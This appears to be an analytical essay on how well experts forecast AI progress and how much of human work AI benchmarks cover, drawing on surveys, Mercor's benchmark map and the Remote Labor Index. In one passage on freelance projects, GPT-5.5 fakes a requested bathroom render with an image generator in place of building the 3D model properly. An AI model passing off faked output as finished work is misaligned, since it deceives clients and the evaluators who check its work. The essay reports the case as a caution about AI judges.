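Forecasters then erred in the other direction, expecting self-driving cars too soon. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could experience them within five years. Some volunteers in Phoenix did ride in them in 2017, but with an employee behind the wheel. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2015 that his team was determined that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence at 16. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. In 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the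 public, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets.

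This history can support both of the opposed inferences about how much work remains. The first successes came within a few years of an expert judgment that they were hard to imagine. Turning those successes into a dependable service took another decade, and sixteen years after Google's announcement the service still covers only a tiny part of American driving.

Some arithmetic helps explain the delay. Suppose a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 miles. A 20-mile demonstration will go well about 98 times in 100, so the problem will look solved, but a fleet that drives a million miles a day will fail a thousand times a day. Most of the later work is finding rare situations, such as a patrol car deliberately blocking a lane, and making the car handle them. A demonstration reveals almost nothing about how many such situations there are.

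### Three bottlenecks and 47%

By 2013 driverless cars had become the standard example of a non-routine task that machines could do. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, used them to argue that the old line had moved. They proposed that almost any task would be open to computers unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks:

- perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered space
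- creative intelligence, such as having original and valuable ideas
- social intelligence, such as negotiating, persuading and caring for people

For their 2013 paper "The Future of Employment", Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a program to predict those judgments from nine O\*NET measures of bottlenecks to automation, and applied it to 702 occupations. The occupations with a probability above 70% that computers could do them accounted for 47% of American employment, and the paper suggested that they might be automatable "over the next decade or two".

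Newspapers often reported Frey and Osborne's estimate as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. But Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers could do, not what employers would decide, so their estimate isn't refuted by the fact that the United States had considerably more jobs in 2023 than in 2013. The 47% is difficult to test directly because nobody has tried AI on a representative sample of whole occupations.

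The order in which Frey and Osborne ranked jobs is easier to judge. They gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of being automatable, roofers 90%, mathematicians about 5% and application developers about 4%. By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it was much further along in programming than in roofing. Mathematicians do more than prove theorems, so their jobs may still be safe, but few people would now rank those jobs as safer from AI than roofers' jobs.

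Some of Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks have predicted the limits of AI better than others. Manipulation still holds machines back, but creative intelligence has predicted poorly, because AI can write songs, make pictures and find original proofs. Frey and Osborne had little reason to expect this in 2013. Erdil quotes their statement that what computers can do depends on whether a programmer can write suitable procedures for "each possible contingency", and points out that deep learning soon proved it wrong. This is a fair criticism of the quoted statement, but Frey and Osborne also gave large data sets as a reason computers could now do non-routine work.

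They also wrote that computers do relatively well when people can define and measure success. Erdil thinks this still matters because developers can use a precise definition to reward a model for good answers during training, though programmers no longer need one to write the rules.

### Extending the latest method

In 2016 Andrew Ng, who then led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, published *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* in Harvard Business Review. His rule was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. A table listed tasks in which software turned one input into one simple output, such as detecting faces in a photograph, predicting from a loan application whether the applicant would repay, and transcribing an audio clip.

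The one-second rule was a good description of AI in 2016, and the title of the piece limited it to that. Erdil notes that the piece omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities people noticed most in 2025. These abilities did not make the rule false, but a reader who took it as the limit of what AI could automate would have expected AI to be unable to write an essay or a computer program. The rule also overestimated AI at some physical skills. A person can decide how to pick up a crumpled shirt in under a second, but this was hard for robots.

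In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued that recent AI was really an advance in statistics that would make prediction cheaper. They expected firms to use more predictions, in surprising places, and human judgment about what to do with them to become more valuable.

Erdil considers this the same mistake in a new form. Between 2012 and 2019 the leading method was supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. This method suits prediction well. The book in effect predicted better supervised learning, but researchers then moved to models that learn from unlabelled text and can write.

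The three economists could reasonably reply that a chatbot produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so cheap prediction did turn out to have surprising uses. But if writing a legal brief counts as prediction, almost any mental task might, including many that the book would have called judgment. The idea fits chatbots only if prediction is defined so broadly that it can't be used to forecast which task AI will do next.

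### What AI researchers expected

The economists' rules were general. In March 2016, Grace (2016) of AI Impacts asked the public to suggest specific tasks that AI couldn't yet do, so that researchers could predict when it would be able to do them. Her starting list included assembling any LEGO set, winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, beating the best human runners over five kilometres of rough terrain, and proving theorems that journals would publish.

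AI Impacts has since run several surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which asked 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks. Each person considered only four tasks, so each task drew about 250 answers. A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. Some forecasts are therefore hard to score, because a task that no laboratory has automated may be feasible but untried.

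The table compares some forecasts with what happened. The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), and the 2023 dates are calculated from the waiting times in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

| Milestone | Survey | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Later: researchers in 2023 still expected it in the future |
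| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due; the 2022 and 2023 surveys gave later dates |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Nearly two decades early, at least for the proofs |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 24 years early |

The newest survey, from December 2024, was no more accurate on the last of these. Todd reports that the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. Twenty-one months later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*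 (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise. The survey specified a solution "without more input from humans", so this one might not count under a strict reading, but 2054 would still look far too late.

Forecasts from a more varied group still differed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most confident quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave 30%. AI's progress also surprised some mathematicians. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, mocked inflated claims about AI online, and the discussion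 led him to bet that it couldn't write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded.

AI has less clearly reached the theorem milestone than the other mathematical one. The theorem milestone requires a system to publish "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems as well as the proofs. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, but people had posed those problems.

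Researchers surveyed in 2023 also got the order of some milestones wrong. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house before AI could prove publishable theorems, and expected both before AI solved a famous open problem. AI has now done the mathematics, but no robot appears to have wired a house. Oddly, the forecast date for solving the open problem was 2050, three years after the date for machines outperforming people at every task. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the dates suggest that respondents thought famous mathematics was harder than all ordinary work put together.

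Grace and colleagues also asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated. The most common type of answer was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, followed by scientific work with 77 and healthcare with 56. The respondents were computer scientists and knew the difficulties of their own work much better than those of plumbing, for example, which could explain their answers.

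These surveys don't show a consistent bias towards predicting slow progress, however. When researchers were asked again in 2022 and 2023 about 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, they gave later dates for 15. They also gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but an earlier date for AI researchers. They had become more cautious about many tasks, including physical ones, even though AI would soon progress faster in mathematics than they had forecast.

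### All tasks and all occupations

The surveys included two questions about complete automation. One was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions came with instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

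| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines should be able to do every occupation at about the same time as they can do every task. Combining tasks may be difficult, but that is arguably one more task, and it is hard to see why it should take 69 years. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They point out that before answering the question about all occupations, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

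Another change of wording had a smaller effect but still doubled the expected wait. Respondents expected machines to master all tasks in 17 years when they were given a probability and asked for a year, but their answers implied 34 years when they were given a year and asked for a probability.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This wide range probably reflects what researchers believed more fairly than either date alone. But pooling doesn't remove the contradiction between the two sets of answers, because it treats them as ordinary uncertainty about a single answer.

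*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which could make the forecast dates too early. The forecasts for mathematics were far too late, so this bias can't explain their error.

### Forecasts scored in 2026

Todd, a writer on AI, argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and later compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, though their predictions would have been quite accurate if "in six months" were read as six to eighteen months.

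Forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, were especially far too low. Its original math problems can take specialists hours or days, and a computer can check the answers. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. In August 2025 Todd joined the expert panel and predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

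| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
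| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 4% after six months and 64% two years later. Someone who saw the first rise and expected two more points every six months would predict 12%. A score can't keep doubling for long, because it can't pass 100%, but forecasters are most likely to mistake rapid progress for slow progress early in the curve.

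Extending the newer trend would therefore have worked better than his more cautious judgment. This is fairly consistent with Erdil's view that extrapolation is useful once AI can do a task at a basic level. FrontierMath already had a score to extrapolate, whereas Ng's readers had none for essay-writing in 2016 and the surveyed researchers had none for famous open problems.

Some forecasts expected progress to be faster than it was. AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, imagined AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. By November, Lifland,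 Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up AI research about as much as the scenario had expected it to five months later. That calculation relies on METR's estimate for a single company, Anthropic, but it shows that a forecast can go from too fast to too slow within a year.

Public predictions about jobs have a worse record of being too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. Only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, a milestone also on Grace's list from 2016. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. The tracker picks the most publicized predictions and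 counts those that come true a few months late as failures, so the 20% success rate means little. But three of the four failures were about AI's role in work, and Todd and most other forecasters had correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment by 2026.

### Whether surprises on tests carry over to other work

Even if experts underestimated AI at mathematics and programming, nobody can directly check whether they underestimated it everywhere, because a forecast can be scored only if someone measures the result. FrontierMath provided a score every few months, but there is no such score for running a school kitchen, so nobody knows whether the experts were too cautious or too bold about what AI could do there.

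The surprises have two plausible explanations. AI may be improving faster than expected at nearly everything, or mainly at tasks where a computer can check the answers, because developers can train a model on millions of checked attempts. Either would lead forecasters to underestimate AI's progress on FrontierMath, so another underestimate on a mathematics benchmark, even a huge one, would be very weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

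Forecasts that depended less on automatic checking are more informative, and their errors were smaller. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than three years too slow, since models almost reached his 2030 figure in 2026. Superforecasters' revenue forecast was at least five months too slow. Most forecasters were about right on employment and total output. This pattern somewhat favours the second explanation, but slow adoption by firms could also produce it.

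One of the surprises does count in favour of broader progress. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and doing work that needs a new idea. The gap was much smaller than he thought, and skill on benchmarks carried over to mathematics that was not in any benchmark.

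Even so, the new problems, like the old ones, had exact statements and proofs that a computer could often check. The same generation of models fell short in Hong's trials of everyday work at Epoch in November 2026, where the tasks lacked those advantages. A forecaster who expected progress in mathematics later than it came has good reason to bring forward her dates for other subjects with checkable answers, such as programming, but much less reason to do so for wiring a house, where the forecasters of 2023 may have been too optimistic.

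## How much human work AI has been tested on

Forecasters discovered that they had underestimated AI at mathematics because they could check their predictions against FrontierMath scores. Two groups have tried to estimate how much other work has a similar test by matching AI benchmarks to the jobs and tasks in O\*NET. Their estimates range from 5% to 85% of American work, depending on what they counted.

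### Many tests of programming and few of management

By March 2026 researchers had built dozens of benchmarks for AI agents, systems that click, type and run programs instead of only answering questions. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 of these benchmarks, containing 72,342 prompts, each the instruction for one test. A benchmark qualified if the agent had to act in an interactive setting, such as a web browser, and at least some prompts resembled real work. The largest benchmarks repeat similar prompts thousands of times, so Wang and colleagues sampled them and ended up with 10,288 prompts.

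They gave these prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5 along with two lists drawn from O\*NET. One list divides work into 23 job families, such as management, and then into occupations and tasks. The other divides it into 41 activities, such as getting information, that occur in many occupations. The model picked every entry that a prompt involved. Two people checked the results for 90 prompts and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

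The prompts were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a job family that employs 7.6% of American workers. Other families whose work is mostly digital had very few:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Most of this work doesn't need a robot, so the limits of robotics can't explain why it has so few tests. We might learn something about it indirectly from programming tests, since people in almost every field use software. But Wang and colleagues point out that a general programming test doesn't cover what is particular to other fields. An agent that can write a program to search a thousand contracts may still give a client bad advice about which one to sign.

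The prompts are also spread unevenly across work activities. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Dealing with other people matters in most jobs, but few prompts test it, and six of the 41 activities matched no prompt.

Even where tests exist, many are simple. About 27% of the prompts need only one activity. Outside computing, business and office work, most of the tests that the researchers could break into steps had six or fewer.

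### Mercor's map

In October 2026, Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with tests and training data, made a more detailed count in *A benchmark map of the US economy*. The company chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model tag each prompt with every O\*NET task it corresponded to. Human experts checked the tags on Mercor's own benchmarks, called APEX. A task counted as covered if it matched at least five prompts.

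By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of O\*NET's 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. Only 208 of the 923 occupations, or 23%, have even one covered task. They are spread very unevenly:

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |
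| Ten families of mostly manual and service work | 15 of 382 |

Legal work looks well tested in Mercor's table, although it supplied only 0.3% of the examples in the earlier study. Both figures can be right, because the table counts an occupation as covered if just one of its tasks is covered. Five prompts on drafting contracts would be enough to count lawyers as covered, even if nobody had tested AI on anything else they do.

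Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. That figure can include work already tried with AI, because of how Mercor chose the benchmarks. Each had to test agents on realistic work and, except for APEX, have at least 25 public prompts. Mercor also excluded benchmarks that the best models have saturated, so a task whose only good test is saturated counts as uncovered even though AI has passed the test. Mercor acknowledges that this could understate coverage of easier tasks, but thinks including saturated benchmarks could overstate coverage.

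Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, because popular benchmarks contain so much software engineering and research. This makes coverage of software look lower than it is. Any incomplete list of benchmarks will also miss some tasks that other benchmarks cover. Mercor says it is hard to tell how large that error could be and calls its results provisional.

Mercor sells tests, so it has a financial interest in customers believing that most work lacks them. Its chief executive announced on November 10 that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to expand its evaluation business (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The university researchers had no tests to sell and found a similar bias towards computing, which makes Mercor's overall picture more credible. However, Mercor borrowed its matching method from them,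 so if language models tend to match prompts to the wrong tasks, both studies could be wrong in the same way.

Foody's announcement also suggests that the map leaves out a good deal of private testing. He writes that Mercor has spent two years building ways to train and evaluate leading models on real work. AI companies don't publish all of those results, so the map is a better guide to what the public can know about AI's abilities than to what developers have tried.

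### Converting tasks into working hours

Counting tasks gives equal weight to something a worker does all day and something she does once a year. Mercor needed to know how much time workers spend on each task, which O\*NET doesn't record. It used estimates from *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies how often workers do a task by how long it takes each time.

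The frequencies come from O\*NET's surveys, in which workers choose among seven answers ranging from "hourly or more" to "yearly or less". The researchers converted these to a number of times per day. For the durations, they first tried asking a language model directly, but its answers added up to more hours than people work. So they asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which task takes longer, for every pair of tasks in an occupation. They used the answers to rank the tasks by length, then looked for durations that fit the ranking and added up to a seven-hour day. They left out the eighth hour to allow for lunch, breaks and work that isn't on O\*NET's list.

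Suppose an office worker takes ten phone calls a day, writes two memos a day and prepares one report a week, which is 0.2 a day. The durations must satisfy:

10 × call + 2 × memo + 0.2 × report = 7 hours

Calls of 18 minutes, memos of an hour and a half and a report of five hours would fit, because calls would take three hours of the seven-hour day, memos three and the report an average of one. Calls of six minutes, memos of two and a half hours and the same report would also fit, and the tasks would rank in the same order by length. But calls would then take up 14% of the day instead of 43%.

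The researchers chose the possible answer with the biggest difference between the longest and shortest tasks, because they assumed that durations vary widely within most occupations. They also required a minimum gap between neighbouring tasks in the ranking. In 64% of occupations no answer met all these conditions, so they dropped parts of the ranking, starting with the shortest task. This left less room for choice than in the example. Even so, the most different alternative they found for each occupation differed from their own answer by an average of 1.5 hours, which is a lot in a seven-hour day.

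The rankings were checked with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations: human-resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives. The estimates put roughly 75% to 83% of pairs of tasks in the same order as the workers' combined ranking did, about as close as a typical worker came to the group. These are all office jobs, so the check provides little evidence about the manual and service jobs that account for much of the uncovered time.

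A job's exposure to AI can look very different when its tasks are weighted by the time they take. A language model could speed up 44% of massage therapists' tasks (weighted by whether they are central to the job), but these tasks, which include writing treatment plans and keeping records, take only an estimated 16% of their working time. For actuaries, the share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time, because they spend most of the day on a few kinds of analysis.

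The 90% figure is probably more reliable than the estimate for any one task, because errors for particular tasks will partly cancel out. Even if the errors mostly ran in one direction and the covered tasks took twice as long as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate, 80% of working hours would still have little or no coverage.

### Why broad categories make coverage look high

The two studies appear to disagree, but mostly they count different things:

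| What is counted | Study | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work activities | Wang and colleagues | 35 of 41 | 85% |
| Job families | Mercor | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| Job families | Wang and colleagues | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Occupations | Mercor | 208 of 923 | 23% |
| Working hours | Mercor | – | About 10% |
| Tasks | Mercor | 924 of 18,797 | 4.9% |

Mercor's rows show the effect most clearly. They all use the same benchmarks and five-prompt rule, so coverage falls from 73% to 4.9% only because the categories get smaller. If each O\*NET task belonged to only one of the 41 activities, an average activity would contain about 458 tasks, and a single matching prompt would be enough to mark the whole activity as covered.

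Getting information can mean taking a patient's history, looking up a torque setting or phoning a witness. It can also mean finding a hotel's address on a website, but an agent's success at that is almost no evidence of how well it would take a patient's history. Wang and colleagues add that many of O\*NET's activities don't specify whether the work is digital or physical, so tests on a computer can count towards activities that people often do by hand.

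The 85% figure would be right if skill at getting information carried over completely from one job to another, because a test in any job would then be a test for all of them. If nothing carried over, even 4.9% would be too high, because a single O\*NET task can include many kinds of work. For example, O\*NET treats preparing "wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases, and contracts" as one task for lawyers, so five prompts about leases would count as covering wills and patents too. The correct figure depends on how far skills transfer, which can't be measured by counting prompts.

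Coverage also depends on which tasks are in the total. Many people who ask about AI and work have computer work in mind. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) identified 2,131 tasks, in 287 occupations, that workers regularly do on a computer. Wang and colleagues counted 5,806 tasks that involve a computer. If all of Mercor's 924 covered tasks were on both lists, coverage would be 43% of the shorter list and 16% of the longer one. These are upper limits, but they show that Mercor's 4.9% is too low for readers interested only in computer work.

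AI has been tested much less on physical work. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) classifies 137 (81%) of 169 O\*NET tasks from seven construction occupations as involving physical movement. It notes that OpenAI's GDPval left out construction and all tasks involving movement. The researchers tried to describe construction tasks from instructional videos, but the videos they kept showed only 59 of the 137 physical tasks. A robotics laboratory that wanted to test the other 78 would first have to work out what movements they involve.

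### Whether the list of tasks is complete

All these percentages depend on O\*NET being a good list of what people do. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, object that the government updates O\*NET infrequently and relies on small survey samples. A job can therefore change considerably before its entry is updated.

*TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford project first released in October, tested the list by asking workers what they do. An automated system interviewed 132 people in six occupations and collected 2,726 reports of tasks. The researchers combined these into 202 statements, which 318 other workers in the same occupations rated for relevance and importance. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted all 202, but *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026)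 cautions that this doesn't mean they have been added to the public database.

Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing entry. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports 118 existing entries for the six occupations, so the additions would lengthen the list by two-thirds, which exaggerates how much work O\*NET misses. When the researchers set aside some workers' reports and compared them with both lists, O\*NET already covered 79% of the tasks and TaskNet covered 89%. Many of the 79 additions must therefore be tasks that workers mention fairly rarely.

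The interviews also missed 25% of O\*NET's entries, or about 30. Some of these may be obsolete, and others may be uncommon, since the project interviewed an average of only 22 people per occupation. TaskNet matched 72.5% of the activities in employers' job advertisements and O\*NET matched 70.2%, so each list on its own misses more than a quarter of what employers ask for.

If O\*NET missed a fifth of the tasks in every occupation, and no benchmark tested any of them, Mercor's 4.9% would fall to 3.9%. The overall estimate would change little, though nobody knows whether the six occupations are typical. The omissions could matter more in particular jobs. According to EconoTimes, Mercor attributes five of the tasks in TaskNet to the spread of AI, including designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing legal material that AI has written. A task list written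 before people did this work can't show whether AI could do it. AI research has the same problem, and *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a task list for that field so that people can track how much of it AI has automated.

### Why some work has no test

AI's results on the 5% may not be a fair guide to the other 95%, because testers didn't choose tasks at random. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers favour fields in which they can easily write the instructions and check the answer. A programming prompt can come with automatic checks, and a thousand agents can attempt it overnight. Testing an agent as a manager requires someone to set its goals, give it a team, and wait months to see whether its decisions were good.

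Mercor found that benchmarks were also more likely to cover tasks in occupations with larger total wages, after allowing for each task's exposure to AI (a judgement that AI could greatly speed it up). This makes commercial sense, because a tool that saves 1% of wages is worth $500 million a year in an occupation that earns $50 billion, but only $5 million in one that earns $500 million. A developer who can pay for one new benchmark will usually choose the occupation with the larger wage bill.

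Work may go untested for reasons other than its difficulty for AI. Mercor finds that benchmarks heavily cover the lawyers' tasks that are exposed to AI, but barely cover any tasks of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed. The secretaries' work presumably didn't look too hard for AI, since the people who judged exposure thought AI could help with it about as much as with the lawyers' work. Legal secretaries are a smaller market, and their work may also be awkward to imitate in a test because so much of it depends on one firm's files, calendar and filing system. Such a test is expensive to build, but the work isn't necessarily difficult for an AI system with access to all three.

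It is harder to tell whether management lacks tests because it is inconvenient to test or because it is difficult for AI. Wang and colleagues describe its goals as ambiguous and its results as hard to verify because they depend on long chains of earlier steps. Those features would discourage benchmark designers, but they would also make it harder to train a model. Physical work is probably the clearest case of tasks that lack tests because they are hard for AI. Erdil expected every system to do badly on a good robotics benchmark, which would leave little reason to build one.

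The gaps in coverage support only part of the argument that the remaining work must be harder. Researchers did start with tasks that were easy to state and score, as the argument assumes. But some work has no test because its market is small, which has nothing to do with difficulty. Mercor also counts some work as uncovered because AI did so well on the tests that they became useless. Neither study measured how easy each task is to check, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to each cause.

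A benchmark for legal secretaries' work would help explain why AI has been tested more on lawyers' tasks. If the models that do well on lawyers' tasks also did well on secretaries' tasks, market size would be a good explanation for the gap. If they did badly, benchmark designers would have unknowingly picked the part of a law firm's work that is easier for AI.

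## What happened when AI was first tested on new kinds of work

A benchmark for work that nobody has measured before is AI's first real test on that work. If the new tasks were no harder for AI than those it had already done, the best models should score about as well on them as on older benchmarks. They have often scored far lower, although on one benchmark their scores rose from under 1% to near the maximum in eight months.

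### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, tested AI on whole projects of the kind freelancers sell online. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 that came with a clear brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The projects included designing products, drawing floor plans, animating advertisements and analysing data. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

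Each AI agent received the same brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass this test. The researchers had tried marking projects against detailed checklists, but work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

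In October 2025, Manus, the best of six AI agents tested, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Professionals had valued those six projects at $1,720 and all 240 at $143,991, so the completed work made up 1.2% of the total value. Judges found poor quality in 46% of about 400 evaluations of the agents' work, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the brief called for eight minutes. The agents' successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

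The judges' 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence that they could recognise acceptable work. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would still agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers also rechecked every piece of AI work the judges had accepted, which is a better safeguard. This would catch bad work the judges had accepted, but not good work they had rejected.

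### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By July 2026 the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved this rate, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best rate today is probably higher.

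The testers had also improved the agents' setup. Each agent now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, if needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the project's budget ran out. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

So the sixfold rise comes from both better models and better tools. A tester could separate the two effects by running one of the 2025 models in the new set-up, but the Center for AI Safety published new results only for the three newer models. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is more direct because both had the new tools, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects.

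Failed attempts also add to what a client pays for each usable project. If Fable 5 had spent up to the $150 cap on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. The true figure is lower, since the testers set the cap high enough for most projects to finish under it. But the client would have had to inspect six or seven pieces of work to find an acceptable one.

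Inspection is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted about the same share of four older models' work as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. It built a crude, misshapen model and faked the picture with an image generator. A person who opens the 3D model sees this at once, but an AI judge that struggles with the software may look only at the picture. Anyone relying on the AI judge would have greatly overestimated how fast AI had improved.

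AI was no less likely to succeed at the projects that took professionals longest than at the short ones. Models still could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a successor to the visual puzzles that were so expensive to solve with o3. ARC Prize, which runs the series, released it in March 2026. Each puzzle is now a small interactive game with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1%.

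By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% in the standard test set-up and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both results. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported 99.9% for an earlier model and called the benchmark saturated.

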